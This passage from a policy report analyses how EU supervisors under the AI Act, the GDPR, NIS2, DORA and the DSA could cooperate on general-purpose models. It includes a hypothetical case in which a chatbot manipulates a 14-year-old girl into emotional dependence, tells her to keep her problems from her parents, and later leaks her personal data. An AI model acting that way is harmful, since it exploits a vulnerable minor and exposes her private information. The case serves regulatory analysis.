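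The second question was whether a lab can train a model on people's data without asking for their consent. It can sometimes rely on a "legitimate interest", but it must have a lawful purpose, need the data for that purpose, and show that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. This depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, for example whether they posted the data publicly and knew that a company might use it for training.

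The last question was what happens if the training was unlawful. If the model still contains personal data, the unlawful training can also make its later use unlawful. A company that deploys someone else's model should check how the developer trained it. If the model is truly anonymous, its later use falls outside the GDPR. In serious cases, an authority could order the developer to erase part of the training data or even the model.

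The opinion leaves authorities to decide most questions case by case and sets no threshold for passing an extraction test. This is reasonable for a technology that changes so quickly, but difficult for authorities with few technical staff. The AI Office could help, because an evaluation that tries to extract memorised text from a model could help the Office assess the model's security and help a data protection authority decide whether the model is anonymous. But no provision obliges the Office to run the test for that authority or to send it the results.

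Authorities and courts have since started to apply these ideas. In February 2025, the Board widened its ChatGPT taskforce to cover AI enforcement generally. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, accepting that Meta could rely on a legitimate interest. In November 2025, separately from the AI Omnibus, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI.

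The AI Omnibus changed one rule on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases and with safeguards, to use such data to detect and correct bias. Recital 9 extends this permission to providers and deployers of other systems and models. A lab could therefore use data on ethnic origin to test whether its model discriminates. The AI Office may welcome such a test while a data protection authority doubts that it was strictly necessary, so each would have good reason to consult the other before deciding.

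Data protection authorities can also use the Digital Services Act. In June 2025, Berlin's authority reported the app of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content, because it considered DeepSeek's transfers of user data to China unlawful. This route is quite useful for a supervisor with little hold over a company in China. *Three Laws, One Challenge*, a note by the law firm Goodwin, warns that duties under one of these laws can lead to duties under the others.

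Joint guidance is most advanced for the platform laws. The European Data Protection Board adopted draft guidelines on the Digital Services Act and the GDPR in September 2025. A month later, it and the Commission published draft guidelines on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The Board was also working with the Commission on joint guidelines for the AI Act and data protection law. The AI Act guidelines would be most useful if they specified which supervisor tests a model for memorised data, who else gets the result, and how long the other supervisors have to object before one of them orders changes.

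### Access under Article 77

Article 77 of the AI Act gives fundamental rights bodies the right to see market surveillance authorities' files. These bodies can include data protection authorities and ombudsmen as well as equality bodies. Recital 36 describes how this should work since the AI Omnibus. The body sends its request to the competent market surveillance authority, and the two must cooperate. The authority must respond "without undue delay", which is not a fixed deadline, so an equality body with an approaching court date may want to ask early.

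A single contact is simpler for companies and for a small equality body that has never dealt with an AI lab. But the body then depends on another authority to find the right documents. Recital 36 limits this dependence by preserving any existing power the body has to ask a company directly. A data protection authority has strong powers of this kind under the GDPR and may rarely need Article 77. Many equality bodies have weaker powers, so they gain the most from Article 77.

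The 2024 text also lets such a body ask the market surveillance authority to test a high-risk system if the documents do not show whether it violated fundamental rights. A test with matched CVs would help the rejected job applicant more than additional documents would.

A fundamental rights body can send an Article 77 request to the AI Office when the Office supervises a chatbot, because the Office is then acting as a market surveillance authority. Article 77 does not clearly apply to the Office's supervision of the model inside the chatbot, which falls under different articles. An equality body could therefore have a right to see the Office's file on a lab's own hiring tool but not its file on the model that caused the discrimination.

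### A chatbot that manipulates minors and reveals personal data

In a hypothetical case set in February 2027, a 14-year-old girl in Portugal talks every evening to a chatbot that the Commission has designated as a very large search engine. The chatbot's provider made the underlying model and has its EU base in Ireland. The chatbot tells her that it would be lonely without her and advises her not to discuss her problems with her parents. She tells it her name, her school and a health problem. The provider later trains a new version of the model on users' conversations, and the new version gives her details to a stranger who asks about the school. Her mother complains to the Portuguese data protection authority.

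| Supervisor | What it can examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Irish data protection authority, with the Portuguese one | Training on the girl's conversations, and the leak | Finding out whether the data can be removed from the model |
| AI Office | Whether the chatbot exploits children's age, which the AI Act bans if significant harm is likely | Proving a pattern and the likelihood of significant harm |
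| Commission's platform team | Risks to minors and mental well-being | The girl was chatting, not searching |
| Portuguese market surveillance authority | Nothing directly, but it can ask the AI Office to act | The Office has up to four months to answer |

The leak is the easier of the two problems. The stranger obtained the girl's details with an ordinary question, so the model is clearly not anonymous under Opinion 28/2024. The Irish authority would normally lead, but Article 66 of the GDPR lets the Portuguese authority take urgent measures in Portugal that last up to three months. It could, for example, ban the lab from training on Portuguese children's conversations. The AI Act gives the Portuguese market surveillance authority no comparable power over this chatbot.

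Manipulation is harder to address. The data protection authority could call the processing unfair, but it cannot enforce the AI Act's ban on manipulation against the chatbot's provider. It should pass the complaint to the market surveillance authority, which can send it to the AI Office through the single point of contact. One girl's conversations may show a single bad exchange rather than a fault in the product, so the Office would need tests with many simulated teenagers, the lab's own research on emotional dependence, and complaints from other countries.

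The platform team must decide whether the conversations belong to a "related system". If they do, it can ask why the lab's risk assessment missed them. Otherwise, its case is limited to what the chatbot finds and presents through search. It also cannot use the articles on manipulative design and minors, because those apply only to platforms. Overlapping rules are another problem. In its 2025 report on the Digital Services Act, the Commission found rules on manipulative design in four other EU laws, including the AI Act and the GDPR, according to CADE's *The Commission published a report assessing the Digital Services Act’s interaction*. The lab could receive several sets of questions about one sentence in which the chatbot called itself lonely.

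The remedies could also conflict. The AI Office might want the lab to check users' ages and monitor conversations for signs of dependence. Both require more personal data about children, which the Irish authority might consider excessive. Alexandersson fears that age checks could in practice become a requirement to show identification. The Irish authority might also order the lab to delete the version that leaked the girl's data, before the Office has tested how that version treats teenagers. The supervisors could solve the second problem with a short consultation, for example by agreeing to take that version off the market but keep a sealed copy for the Office. The first is a real disagreement about what protects children better, and they should settle it before the lab starts building an age check.

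If the lab has an annual turnover of €10 billion, the AI Act allows a fine of up to €700 million (7%) for the banned practice, the Digital Services Act up to €600 million (6%), and the GDPR up to €400 million (4%). The leak and the manipulation are different facts, so a GDPR fine for the leak would not limit the others. But if the AI Office and the platform team both punish the manipulation, they would have to meet the conditions in *bpost*, and the second decision would have to take the first fine into account. The Commission takes both decisions, so it could hardly claim not to know about the other case.

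## Working with cybersecurity and financial supervisors

Models that can break into computer systems also concern cybersecurity supervisors, and financial supervisors have a similar interest in models that most large banks depend on. Companies must report problems to these supervisors within hours or days, often sooner than a model provider must report to the AI Office. But EU law rarely requires the supervisors to tell the Office what they learn.

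### Who receives cybersecurity reports

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises governments, runs the EU's database of software vulnerabilities and helps countries prepare for large attacks. It cannot fine companies or order them to fix products. Most incident reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which helps the victim and warns others who may be at risk.

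Most of these reports are filed under two laws, the NIS2 Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act. NIS2 covers 18 critical sectors, including energy, health and public administration, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Makers of software and hardware have had to report under the Cyber Resilience Act since 11 September 2026, and the rest of that law will apply by 11 December 2027. Financial firms report under a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

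| Rules | Who reports what | Who receives the report | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | Organisations in critical sectors report significant incidents | The national CSIRT or cybersecurity authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers report flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting, and severe security incidents | A national CSIRT and ENISA, at the same time | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the notice of an incident |
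| DORA, Article 19 | Financial firms report major technology incidents | Their financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major and at most 24 hours after noticing it; an update in 72 hours; final report a month later |
| AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories with a systemic-risk model report serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office | 5 days |

None of the first three laws requires anyone to forward these reports to the AI Office. NIS2 dates from 2022, before the Office existed. The directive requires each country to send ENISA a summary of incidents every three months, but the figures are anonymous and aggregated, so they are unlikely to reveal which model an attacker used.

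The Cyber Resilience Act partly links cybersecurity and AI supervisors. CSIRTs must give national authorities the information they need to check digital products. If a product is also a high-risk AI system, the market surveillance authority under the AI Act checks it, so one authority could see both the security flaw and the AI problem. This will help little before December 2027. It also won't cover most chatbots, because the Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't apply to services that people only use through a website.

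Suppose an AI agent breaks into a Spanish hospital's computer systems. The hospital must warn the Spanish CSIRT within a day, but it probably won't know which model the agent ran on. The CSIRT may work that out from the logs a week later. It can then tell the AI Office, but it doesn't have to. The lab may not know that someone used its model for the attack. After the Hugging Face attack, the developer identified the models.

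CSIRTs would help the Office more by reporting only attacks they have traced to a particular model, along with the model's version, than by sending it every report. Most incidents have nothing to do with general-purpose models, and the Office has a small staff.

### The 2026 Action Plan

The Commission published its Action Plan on 7 July 2026. It is a policy document and creates no new duties for companies. It contains nine key actions:

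| Action | Who is responsible | Date |
|---|---|---|
| An EU capacity to evaluate AI models, including for cybersecurity | Commission | 2027 |
| A blueprint for giving European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | Commission, with ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 |
| A secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity work | ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre | Last quarter of 2026 |
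| Guidance on AI-powered attacks and on using AI safely for defence | ENISA | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Better ways to handle the growing number of vulnerabilities | Commission, member states, ENISA and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| A pilot campaign to repair critical open-source software | ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 |
| A competition to develop AI that helps to fix vulnerabilities | Commission, with ENISA and the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre | Last quarter of 2026 |
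| Computing power for testing and running models for cyber defence | Commission and member states | No date |
| Training for cybersecurity professionals | Commission, member states and industry | Last quarter of 2026 |

Several of these deadlines were still ahead in early December. ENISA has been testing leading models since September, and in November it published a report on how AI is changing cyberattacks and defence. Euronews summarised the report's main warning in its headline, *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026). The AI Board received an update on the plan at its 17 September meeting, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026).

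Most of the plan is about defending networks, and only the evaluation capacity is meant to support the AI Office directly. It would offer independent European evaluations of models and their safeguards. Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The Code of Practice already requires providers to give the Office any available reports from outside evaluators, so the Office would receive these results without a new arrangement. The capacity is not due until 2027.

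ENISA's testing platform will let users learn how well a model finds and repairs flaws. The plan states that the platform is not for checking compliance with the AI Act, and the European Commission reasonably argues that the two kinds of test need different skills. But a team that watches a model attack a simulated power grid may discover something the AI Office ought to know. The plan has ENISA collect the combined results but does not state that the Office will receive them.

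The plan also encourages the NIS Cooperation Group, where member states, the Commission and ENISA discuss cybersecurity policy, to assess critical infrastructure together with the AI Board "as appropriate". Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations that rely on negotiated access to American models. That description is fair because the blueprint on access will not oblige a provider to let anyone in Europe use its model.

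### Access to Claude Mythos

The Commission had already experienced this weakness in the spring. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but considered its hacking abilities too dangerous for a general release. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Anthropic shared the model with 12 US technology companies and about 40 other organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. POLITICO asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contacts with the company. Only Germany's BSI confirmed it was in talks, and it could not test the model. *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026) reports that the BSI's president had announced the contact herself.

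The EU institutions also lacked access at first. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 28 April that the Commission had no access. It also reports that Anthropic had briefed the Bank of England but had not given the European Central Bank (ECB) an equivalent briefing. Euro area finance ministers, the ECB and several member states demanded access. According to The Next Web, Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day, but no European institution could see the findings.

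In May, OpenAI offered the EU access to one of its models. Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Anthropic then met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and offered ENISA access to Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency to get it. But the EU first had to set up security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, and the two sides still had to agree on terms, according to a source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

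In June, days after Anthropic released a less powerful model called Fable 5 to the public, the US Department of Commerce sent the company an export control directive. Anthropic said the directive required it to suspend all access by non-US nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to the preview (German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*). CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) instead describes an order to take both models offline worldwide. The Commission responded that such controls should not discriminate, according to the headline of Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

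The Commission announced on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reports that ENISA could also use OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. ENISA had received Astra within about a week of its release, but got access to Mythos five months after Anthropic first announced it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) notes that selected partners had by then been using Mythos 5 for three months. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, it is not public which version of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing or with which safeguards. This matters because a model with strong filters may look much safer than the same model without them.

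ENISA's tests are voluntary, since only the Commission can demand access to a model. No provision requires ENISA to send its findings to the AI Office. The article nevertheless presents the tests as an early example of supervision under the AI Act.

Legal powers might not have helped in April. The Commission's powers over models did not start until August, and Anthropic could have argued that the AI Act does not cover a model that is not on the EU market. Any company that keeps a dangerous model from European customers could make the same argument, even though attackers elsewhere might develop similar abilities.

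Anthropic had a good reason to limit access, since every additional user could misuse or leak the model. The Action Plan accepts that restrictions may be justified on safety grounds and mainly criticises the lack of clear criteria for who gets access. Its blueprint should include such criteria and a plan for how the EU will respond if a provider or a foreign government withdraws access. After the events of June, the response plan may prove more useful than the criteria.

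### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses separately and reported them to the US government. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reports that the companies have not identified the affected standards. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027.

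It is less clear what European authorities knew beforehand. *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the companies quickly told the US government and discussed with it what to make public. Neither this article nor Johnson's account mentions notice to the EU, but the companies or the US government may have warned European authorities confidentially.

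The EU's public reactions don't settle the question either. On 3 December, two days before the companies' statement, the Commission said it shared the US National Security Agency's concerns about existing encryption. It called for the rapid adoption of the Quantum Act, a proposed EU law, but kept 2030 as the target for protecting critical infrastructure (Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν*). German cybersecurity authorities did not rule out shorter deadlines (Claessens (2026), in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*). Italy's cybersecurity agency warned on 5 December that AI could undermine current cryptography (Euronews (2026), in *Угроза системам шифрования*). All three could have been responding to the US agency's public advice.

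EU law probably didn't require the companies to tell any European authority:

- Under the AI Act, a discovery alone is not a serious incident. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks could cover a model's ability to find such weaknesses, if it applies to unreleased models, but Article 55 sets no deadline for telling the AI Office about a discovery.
- Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must report a flaw in their own products if attackers are already exploiting it. The companies' own software may well use the affected cryptography, but they have not reported any attacks. Article 15 lets anyone report a vulnerability to a CSIRT or ENISA voluntarily.
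- NIS2 requires reports of significant incidents, and a mathematical discovery is not an incident. The directive also has a voluntary procedure, in which a CSIRT acts as an intermediary between the person who finds a flaw and those who have to fix it.

These rules suit an ordinary software flaw, which one manufacturer can usually fix. But a weakness in widely used cryptography affects thousands of products, and replacing that cryptography takes years. A few months' notice would therefore be valuable to a European government, especially because the two companies plan to finish their own migration years before the EU's 2030 target.

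A general duty to report such discoveries would be risky, though, because the details could leak and some governments might want to use the weakness for spying. The EU could instead require a short confidential notice to the Commission stating that a serious weakness exists and how urgent it is, but leaving out the method. The AI Office would learn what the model can do, and the NIS Cooperation Group could act on the weakness itself, since it already coordinates the EU's move to post-quantum cryptography, according to the European Commission's *EU Roadmap on Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

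### How one model can threaten many banks

Banks share the risk from weak cryptography, but they can also create a risk by depending on the same AI model. Suppose instead that 20 large banks each use a different model to screen payments for fraud, and that each model has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. One bank would have a failure every five days on average. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least ten banks fail on the same day is about one in 600 trillion.

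If all 20 banks use one model with a 1% chance of failing each day, the average number of failures is the same as if each bank used a separate model with that risk. But all the banks fail together about once every hundred days. Each bank's own risk looks unchanged, so a supervisor who examines the banks one at a time would miss the difference.

A joint failure can spread because banks use incoming payments to make outgoing ones. If the model blocks legitimate payments, the receiving banks run short of cash and may delay their own payments. Businesses then can't pay staff or suppliers, and worried customers may withdraw money. A shared model can also cause problems without failing. If it rates every construction company as slightly riskier, many banks might cut lending to the sector at the same time, which could cause the defaults the model predicted.

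The harm from a shared model's failure depends on what banks can use instead. A bank that can return to an older model within an hour, or let staff approve urgent payments, will probably be disrupted for only a morning. A shared model may also fail less often than 20 mediocre ones. Supervisors therefore have to weigh fewer failures against larger ones, and they can only do that if they know which banks use which model.

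### Who supervises financial risks

| Body | Main role | What it can do about a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| National financial supervisors | Supervise smaller banks, insurers and other financial firms | Make a firm correct its systems or reduce its dependence on a supplier |
| European Central Bank | Directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area | The same for those banks, and compare them with one another |
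| European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) | Monitors the financial system as a whole | Issue warnings and recommendations, which are not binding |
| The three European supervisory authorities, for banking (EBA), insurance and pensions (EIOPA) and markets (ESMA) | Draft technical rules and coordinate national supervisors | Oversee critical technology suppliers together |

Article 74(7) of the AI Act requires national supervisors to report to the ECB without delay anything they learn as market surveillance authorities that could matter to its supervision of a bank. The article does not mention the AI Office.

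Most of the ECB's recent work on AI is about attacks on banks. In April 2026, its supervisors prepared to question banks about their readiness for Anthropic's Mythos model (Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026)). The ECB called banks together in the week of 25 May. In July, Claudia Buch, chair of its Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the most significant banks and asked for an action plan with concrete measures by 31 October (Ara's *The ECB demands of European banks a plan to protect themselves* (2026)).

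The banks had to prepare without access to Mythos, the tool that worried their supervisors. Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, said that this lack of access made the problem more serious but was "not an excuse for inaction", according to The Standard's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI assisted cyberattacks*. Large American banks with early access were already fixing scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) notes that DORA sets rules for managing technology risks but does not give banks or supervisors a right to use an outside company's AI.

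Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had similar concerns and worked with the country's financial supervisors on the threat. Board member Michael Theurer warned that companies without access could come to depend on state help, according to it-daily's *Banks worried*.

IEP Bocconi's *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response* proposes a one-off European check of banks, led by the ECB, whose results would affect the yearly review that sets their capital requirements. It suggests getting outside technical support, if possible from Anthropic. A European check makes sense because the largest banks operate across borders and use much of the same software. Relying on Anthropic is more questionable because the company would be helping to judge a danger that its own product creates. ENISA now has access to the company's model and could give more independent advice.

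In December 2025, scientific advisers to the ESRB identified the concentration of suppliers and the use of similar models as ways AI could increase systemic risk. The same year, the EBA compared the AI Act's requirements with banking law and found no significant contradictions. This suggests that banks can comply with both, but it doesn't show that supervisors have enough information about the models that banks share.

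### Overseeing critical technology suppliers

Among financial rules, DORA comes closest to providing for supervision of a model that many firms use. Financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, including subcontractors that support critical functions. The three European supervisory authorities use these registers to identify suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. They consider how many important firms rely on a supplier, what they use it for, and how easily they could replace it.

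Each critical supplier has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer. The overseer works with a joint examination team of staff from the three authorities and from the supervisors of the firms that use the supplier. The national financial and cybersecurity authorities that deal with the supplier in its home country can choose to join. The team can request documents, question staff and inspect premises.

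The overseer has limited power to enforce its conclusions. It can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months, if the supplier refuses to provide information or admit inspectors. But it can only recommend fixes, not order them, and the supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendations or explain why it will not. As a last resort, financial supervisors can make the firms they supervise suspend or end their use of the service.

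The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Many banks use general-purpose models through a cloud provider, so a supervisory team could examine how that provider delivers a model and what happens if the service stops. The team would find it harder to learn why the model itself makes mistakes, because the lab that developed it has most of that knowledge.

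The AI Office can test the model but doesn't have the registers that show which banks depend on it. A joint examination team would therefore benefit from including a member of the Office's staff, but DORA doesn't provide for one. The Commission, like the ECB, the ESRB and ENISA, has an observer in the Oversight Forum, where supervisors discuss critical suppliers. It could send someone from the AI Office, or at least let the Office read the Forum's papers.

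### Which links lead to the AI Office

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| CSIRTs or ENISA forward cybersecurity reports to the AI Office | Absent |
| ENISA sends the AI Office results from its own tests of models | Absent |
| The AI Office warns ENISA or CSIRTs about a dangerous capability | Absent |
| National AI Act authorities cooperate with CSIRTs and ENISA on digital products that are high-risk AI systems | Legal duty, "as appropriate" |
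| ENISA advises the Commission as a permanent member of the advisory forum | Legal right to a seat, but only an advisory role |
| The NIS Cooperation Group works with the AI Board | Invitation in the Action Plan |
| Financial supervisors forward incident reports to the AI Office | Absent |
| The AI Office joins a joint examination team | Absent |
| The Commission attends the Oversight Forum | Legal right to a seat, not specifically for the AI Office |
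| The Commission gives the ESRB the information it needs | Legal duty under Article 15 of the ESRB's founding regulation |
| The AI Board invites cybersecurity or financial bodies to its meetings | Allowed by Article 65 of the AI Act, case by case |

The duty towards the ESRB binds the Commission, and therefore the AI Office, so the ESRB could argue that it is entitled to the Office's findings on a model that many banks use. The Office could reply that the duty applies only "in accordance with Union legislation", which includes the AI Act's confidentiality rules. A summary without trade secrets would probably satisfy both sides. The ECB and national supervisors could then learn of the findings through the ESRB, of which they are members.

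The AI Board could invite ENISA or the ECB without any change to the law. It discussed AI capabilities and incidents on 18 November, but the European Commission's published summary, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), doesn't mention either body.

### A morning of blocked payments

Suppose that one Monday in March 2027, a lab updates a model that 25 banks in eight countries use through the same fraud-screening company. By nine o'clock, the banks are blocking thousands of legitimate payments. At ten they classify this as a major incident, so they must notify their supervisors by two in the afternoon. National supervisors pass the reports to the EBA and, for the large banks, to the ECB.

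By evening, the ECB can see that many of the reports name the same screening company. The banks' registers may show that the lab is a subcontractor, but probably not which version of the model was running. The ECB can press the banks to switch to their backup systems. A lead overseer can step in only if the screening company or the lab is on the list of critical suppliers.

The AI Office may know nothing about this yet. The lab could argue that it has no serious incident to report, because a morning of blocked payments is not an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The banks and their supervisors don't have to inform the Office. Once told, the Office could ask the lab that same day what the update had changed and whether other customers had received it. If hospitals or energy companies use the same version, a call from the ECB to the AI Office on Monday evening might spare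 them the same failure on Tuesday.

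## Formal arrangements for cooperation: what exists and what is missing

An ECB official can easily call the AI Office, but only if they know whom to call and feel free to do so. Formal arrangements make such contact routine. EU law provides quite a few of these arrangements for AI systems but very few for general-purpose models.

### Five forms of cooperation

Arrangements between supervisors differ in how hard they are to refuse. From the most binding to the least, they are:

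- A body that settles disputes by binding decision. It can overrule a supervisor.
- A legal duty to assist. A supervisor that receives a valid request must answer it, though it may have some say over what it sends.
- A joint team. Staff from several authorities work on one company or case and follow a common plan, but their employers can often choose whether to lend them.
- A written working arrangement, such as a memorandum of understanding. Two bodies agree on contacts, response times and what they will tell each other. Usually neither can enforce it in court.
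- A standing forum. Members meet regularly and discuss, and they can go home and do as they like.

This order is a poor guide to how useful the arrangements are. Colleagues in a joint team who talk every week will probably learn more from each other than two authorities that exchange formal requests.

| Form | For general-purpose models | For AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Binding dispute settlement | Does not exist | The Commission decides on contested national measures |
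| Legal duty to assist | Partial: the AI Office must supply model information, but only for high-risk cases | Required between national authorities, and from them to the AI Office |
| Joint team | Does not exist | Optional, for the AI Office's investigations |
| Written working arrangement | Optional | Optional |
| Standing forum | Required: the AI Board | Required: the AI Board and its sub-group of market surveillance authorities |

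Article 81 of the AI Act sets out the dispute procedure for AI systems. It starts when a national authority takes a measure against a system and another authority or the Commission objects, as the law firm CMS explains in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. The Commission then consults the authority and the company and decides whether the measure is justified. Under the 2024 text, it has six months to decide, or 60 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If Spain ordered the recruitment firm's hiring tool off its market and Ireland objected, the Commission's decision would settle the matter for the whole EU.

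Article 81 doesn't cover disputes about models, because national authorities have no power to take measures against models. It also leaves the decision to the Commission. That works for a dispute between Spain and Ireland, but not for one between Spain and the AI Office, because the office is part of the Commission. If Spain and the AI Office disagreed about whether a lab and a software company belong to the same undertaking, only the EU's courts could decide. The Spanish government could also sue the Commission for ignoring a request under Article 75(2a), but a judgment would probably take more than a year.

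The lack of written agreements is the easiest gap to fill. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the AI Office conclude agreements with other EU bodies, like the memorandum between the European Data Protection Supervisor and ENISA. There is no public evidence that the Office has signed one with ENISA, the ECB or the European Data Protection Board. Such an agreement needs no new legislation. It could name a contact on each side and list the findings each would share, but it could not override confidentiality rules.

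### What the AI Board can do

The AI Board is the one forum that the law requires for work on models. Article 66 gives it a long list of tasks, and many of them concern matters such as test environments and AI literacy. Four bear on systemic risk:

- It advises on how to apply the Act, in particular on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models.
- It gives the Commission opinions on the scientific panel's qualified alerts, and receives member states' opinions on them.
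- It gathers national experience of supervising AI systems, especially systems that contain general-purpose models.
- It can issue recommendations and written opinions on its own initiative, for example on codes of practice.

The third task is the most promising, because the Board is the obvious place to discover that complaints from several countries involve the same model. But Article 66 only sets out what the Board may do, and no article requires authorities to bring their complaints to the Board.

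The Board's opinions do not bind the Commission. Its opinions on codes of practice are probably the most influential, since the Commission must take "utmost account" of them. The Board used this role once for models, when it endorsed the Code of Practice in August 2025. The Office must also consult the Board before it evaluates a model.

The member states' representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, and those rules govern how it votes on everything else. In practice, the Board seems to prefer consensus to voting. Every decision recorded in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), the minutes of the 24 March 2025 session, was made by consensus. This suits small countries, but it also makes it hard for the Board to criticise the Commission, because a few reluctant governments can weaken an opinion.

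Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the European Data Protection Supervisor attend Board meetings as observers. The secretariats of the European Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees asked to become observers too, and in March 2025 the Board decided to analyse their request further. Observer status could help Parliament follow enforcement, but governments may speak less openly in front of an institution they negotiate with.

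Until now, the Board's chair has changed every six months with the Council presidency. The European Commission reports that on 18 November 2026 the Board endorsed new rules under which members will elect a chair for two years. This should help with systemic risk, because investigations of model providers can easily last longer than six months, and a chair with a two-year term can follow up in the autumn on an incident from the spring.

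### The sub-groups

Most of the Board's detailed work happens in its sub-groups, and two of them matter here.

The standing sub-group of market surveillance authorities also serves as the administrative cooperation group for AI under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. Similar groups already exist for products such as toys and lifts, and national inspectors use them to compare methods and plan joint checks. In a letter of 28 July 2025, *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups*, the European Commission's AI Office asked each country for one technical-level representative from its single point of contact, and one substitute. Countries that had not yet chosen an authority could nominate somebody provisionally.

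According to the letter, only market surveillance authorities and the Commission may attend these meetings. This makes it easier to discuss open cases, but it excludes ENISA and the equality bodies. Each country has one seat, so the group also depends on how well each representative knows what colleagues at home are doing. A representative from a telecoms regulator may not know, for example, that the labour inspectorate has received three complaints about hiring tools.

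The other is the steering group on general-purpose AI, one of several thematic groups that help the Commission with particular subjects. It has at least one documented task, as the AI Office invited it to a briefing on the third draft of the Code of Practice in April 2025. Its members need not come from the authorities that check products. According to Portugal's digital government portal, the digital government agency ARTE represents the country in the group, while the communications regulator ANACOM sits in the sub-group on banned practices. The government has announced ANACOM as Portugal's market surveillance authority, so ANACOM rather than ARTE will investigate the hiring tool.

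### The Board's record on systemic risk

The Board held ten meetings between September 2024 and November 2026, on average about 89 days apart. That interval is reasonable for work on guidelines but far too slow for responding to an incident. For example, the Hugging Face attack happened in July 2026, between the eighth meeting on 11 June and the ninth on 17 September.

According to the public record, the Board has learned about systemic risk more often than it has made decisions about it. In March 2025 the AI Office's safety team gave a technical briefing on recent developments, and the minutes record "keen interest" among members in closer collaboration on AI safety. The minutes list next steps for most other items but none for this one. Several members also asked for more consultation and more time to respond to drafts.

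A year later, the Board hardly discussed models. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026) describes a meeting on industrial uptake, the labelling of AI-generated content, the Omnibus negotiations and test environments for companies. The ninth meeting included the update on the cybersecurity Action Plan. At the tenth, members reviewed AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, and heard from the chair of the scientific panel. National authorities also described their work on banned practices.

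The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that on 16 November the AI Office told the forum about its enforcement activities. The Commission's account of the Board's meeting two days later mentions no such update. The Board may well have had one, perhaps in more detail than the Commission wanted to publish. But it would be a problem if industry and civil society heard more about the first investigations than the member states did.

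The European Commission lists six documents that the Board has endorsed. Three are about technical standards, one about medical devices and one about labelling AI-generated content. The sixth, the assessment of the Code of Practice, is the only one that concerns the duties of model providers. The list contains no opinion on an incident, a particular model or the threshold for systemic risk.

It would be unfair to read too much into this. The Commission could not enforce the rules for models until August 2026, so there was little enforcement to advise on, and the minutes record a member's position only if that member asks. Still, the Board can write an opinion without anyone's permission and could, for example, recommend that every national authority record the name and version of the underlying model when it opens a case.

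### How data protection, banking and competition do it

Other EU supervisors have cooperated for much longer, and three systems offer useful comparisons.

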